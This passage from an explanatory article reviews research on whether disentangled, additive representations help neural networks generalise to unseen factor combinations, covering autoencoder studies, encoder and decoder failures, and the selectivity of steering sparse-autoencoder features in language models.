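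These scores are hard to interpret by themselves. In one constructed example in the paper, codes with no information about the second factor still score 0.56 after rescaling. The comparison with the baseline is more informative and indicates that the models are partly additive.

The average absolute cosine between directions for different factors was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network, where zero would mean exactly orthogonal. Training brings the directions closer to orthogonal, but two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of some of these models' codes, would be closer still, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

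Models with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This held for classifiers trained on 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the combinations, and also when the researchers used captions instead of trained classifiers. The correlation is consistent with the theorem, but better training could improve both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

### Why earlier studies found no benefit

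Studies of variational autoencoders had been more discouraging. Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) directly studied new combinations in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained ordinary autoencoders, β-VAE and FactorVAE without certain images, then tested how well the models reconstructed those images.

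The networks generalised when the training data lacked only a small region of combinations, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner. They failed when it lacked every square in the right half of the image, even though it included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. The DCI disentanglement score did not affect whether the networks succeeded, only the kind of error they made. Networks with low scores tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while those with high scores drew the most similar shape that had appeared there in training.

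The failure came partly from the decoder. When Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factor values, it still could not generate the missing combinations. This is consistent with the theorem that a modular and informative encoder has a modular decoder, because that theorem is about recovering factors from codes. Drawing a square on the right requires generating a whole image, in which each pixel depends on shape and position together.

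The encoder can fail as well. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, trained networks on pairs of images to produce a new image with one factor from the second image and the rest from the first. The codes were highly disentangled, typically scoring above 0.95. But the encoders misplaced combinations missing from training, often putting them among the codes of combinations they had seen. For example, a square on the right came out in the correct position but as an ellipse.

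These encoders looked like product functions on the training combinations but were not product functions on the full set. The failures are therefore not evidence against the usefulness of a true product function.

The studies also used different tasks. Montero and colleagues tested image reconstruction, mostly without labels, while both papers by Uselis and colleagues tested classification with labelled factors. The pattern of missing data matters as well as the amount. Removing squares from half of the positions excludes only a sixth of the combinations of shape and position, which is well within the range where ResNet-50 generally succeeded. But the missing positions form one large block, so the network has no nearby examples of squares.

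Disentanglement scores sometimes predict generalisation. Uselis and colleagues (2026) cite work by Abbasi and colleagues, who found that CLIP models with higher scores were better at recognising unusual pairs of adjectives and objects.

### Separate features with overlapping effects

Researchers want to change one concept in a language model without affecting others. Mueller and colleagues tested whether this is possible in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using features extracted by sparse autoencoders. Most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over several features.

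For each concept value, such as past tense, they took the feature that correlated with it most strongly and raised it to five times its maximum in the training data. They then used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how far each concept had shifted. Their selectivity score divides the shift in the intended value by the sum of the shifts in all values of the other concepts.

Mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect. The four concepts have 11 values in total, and on average eight of these belong to concepts other than the intended one. A typical side effect was therefore roughly 15 to 50 per cent as large as the intended effect. A few features were much more selective than the rest.

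When the researchers changed two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or more. The effects of colour and shape add perfectly in the map m too, although they lie along the same direction.

High disentanglement scores can coexist with poor selectivity because the scores measure how features respond to the text, while the intervention tests how later layers respond to the features. Even if a modular decoder exists, the later layers need not use it. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it. Selectivity may also be poor because no sentence in the training data produced a value five times the maximum, so the model may respond to it unusually.

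### Factors chosen in advance

All these studies start from a list of factors, and R², like modularity, depends on that list. Suppose an object is at distance 1 or 2 from the centre of an image, in one of four perpendicular directions, and the codes are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. R² is 1 if we take these coordinates as the factors, but 0.9 if we take distance and direction.

Shai and colleagues knew the correct factors because they had built the five processes, and they could calculate the belief about each process exactly. Ordinary text comes with no list of its factors. The researchers expect larger models to separate factors too, but say that finding the subspaces without knowing the factors will require new tools.

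The vision datasets consist mostly of rendered or arranged scenes in which a few chosen factors vary over a grid. Mueller and colleagues used sentences from an artificial grammar and four categorical concepts, so they do not know how their results would change with continuous concepts or more varied text. They also measured only the concepts they labelled, so if changing the feature for past tense also made a sentence more formal, none of their classifiers would detect it.
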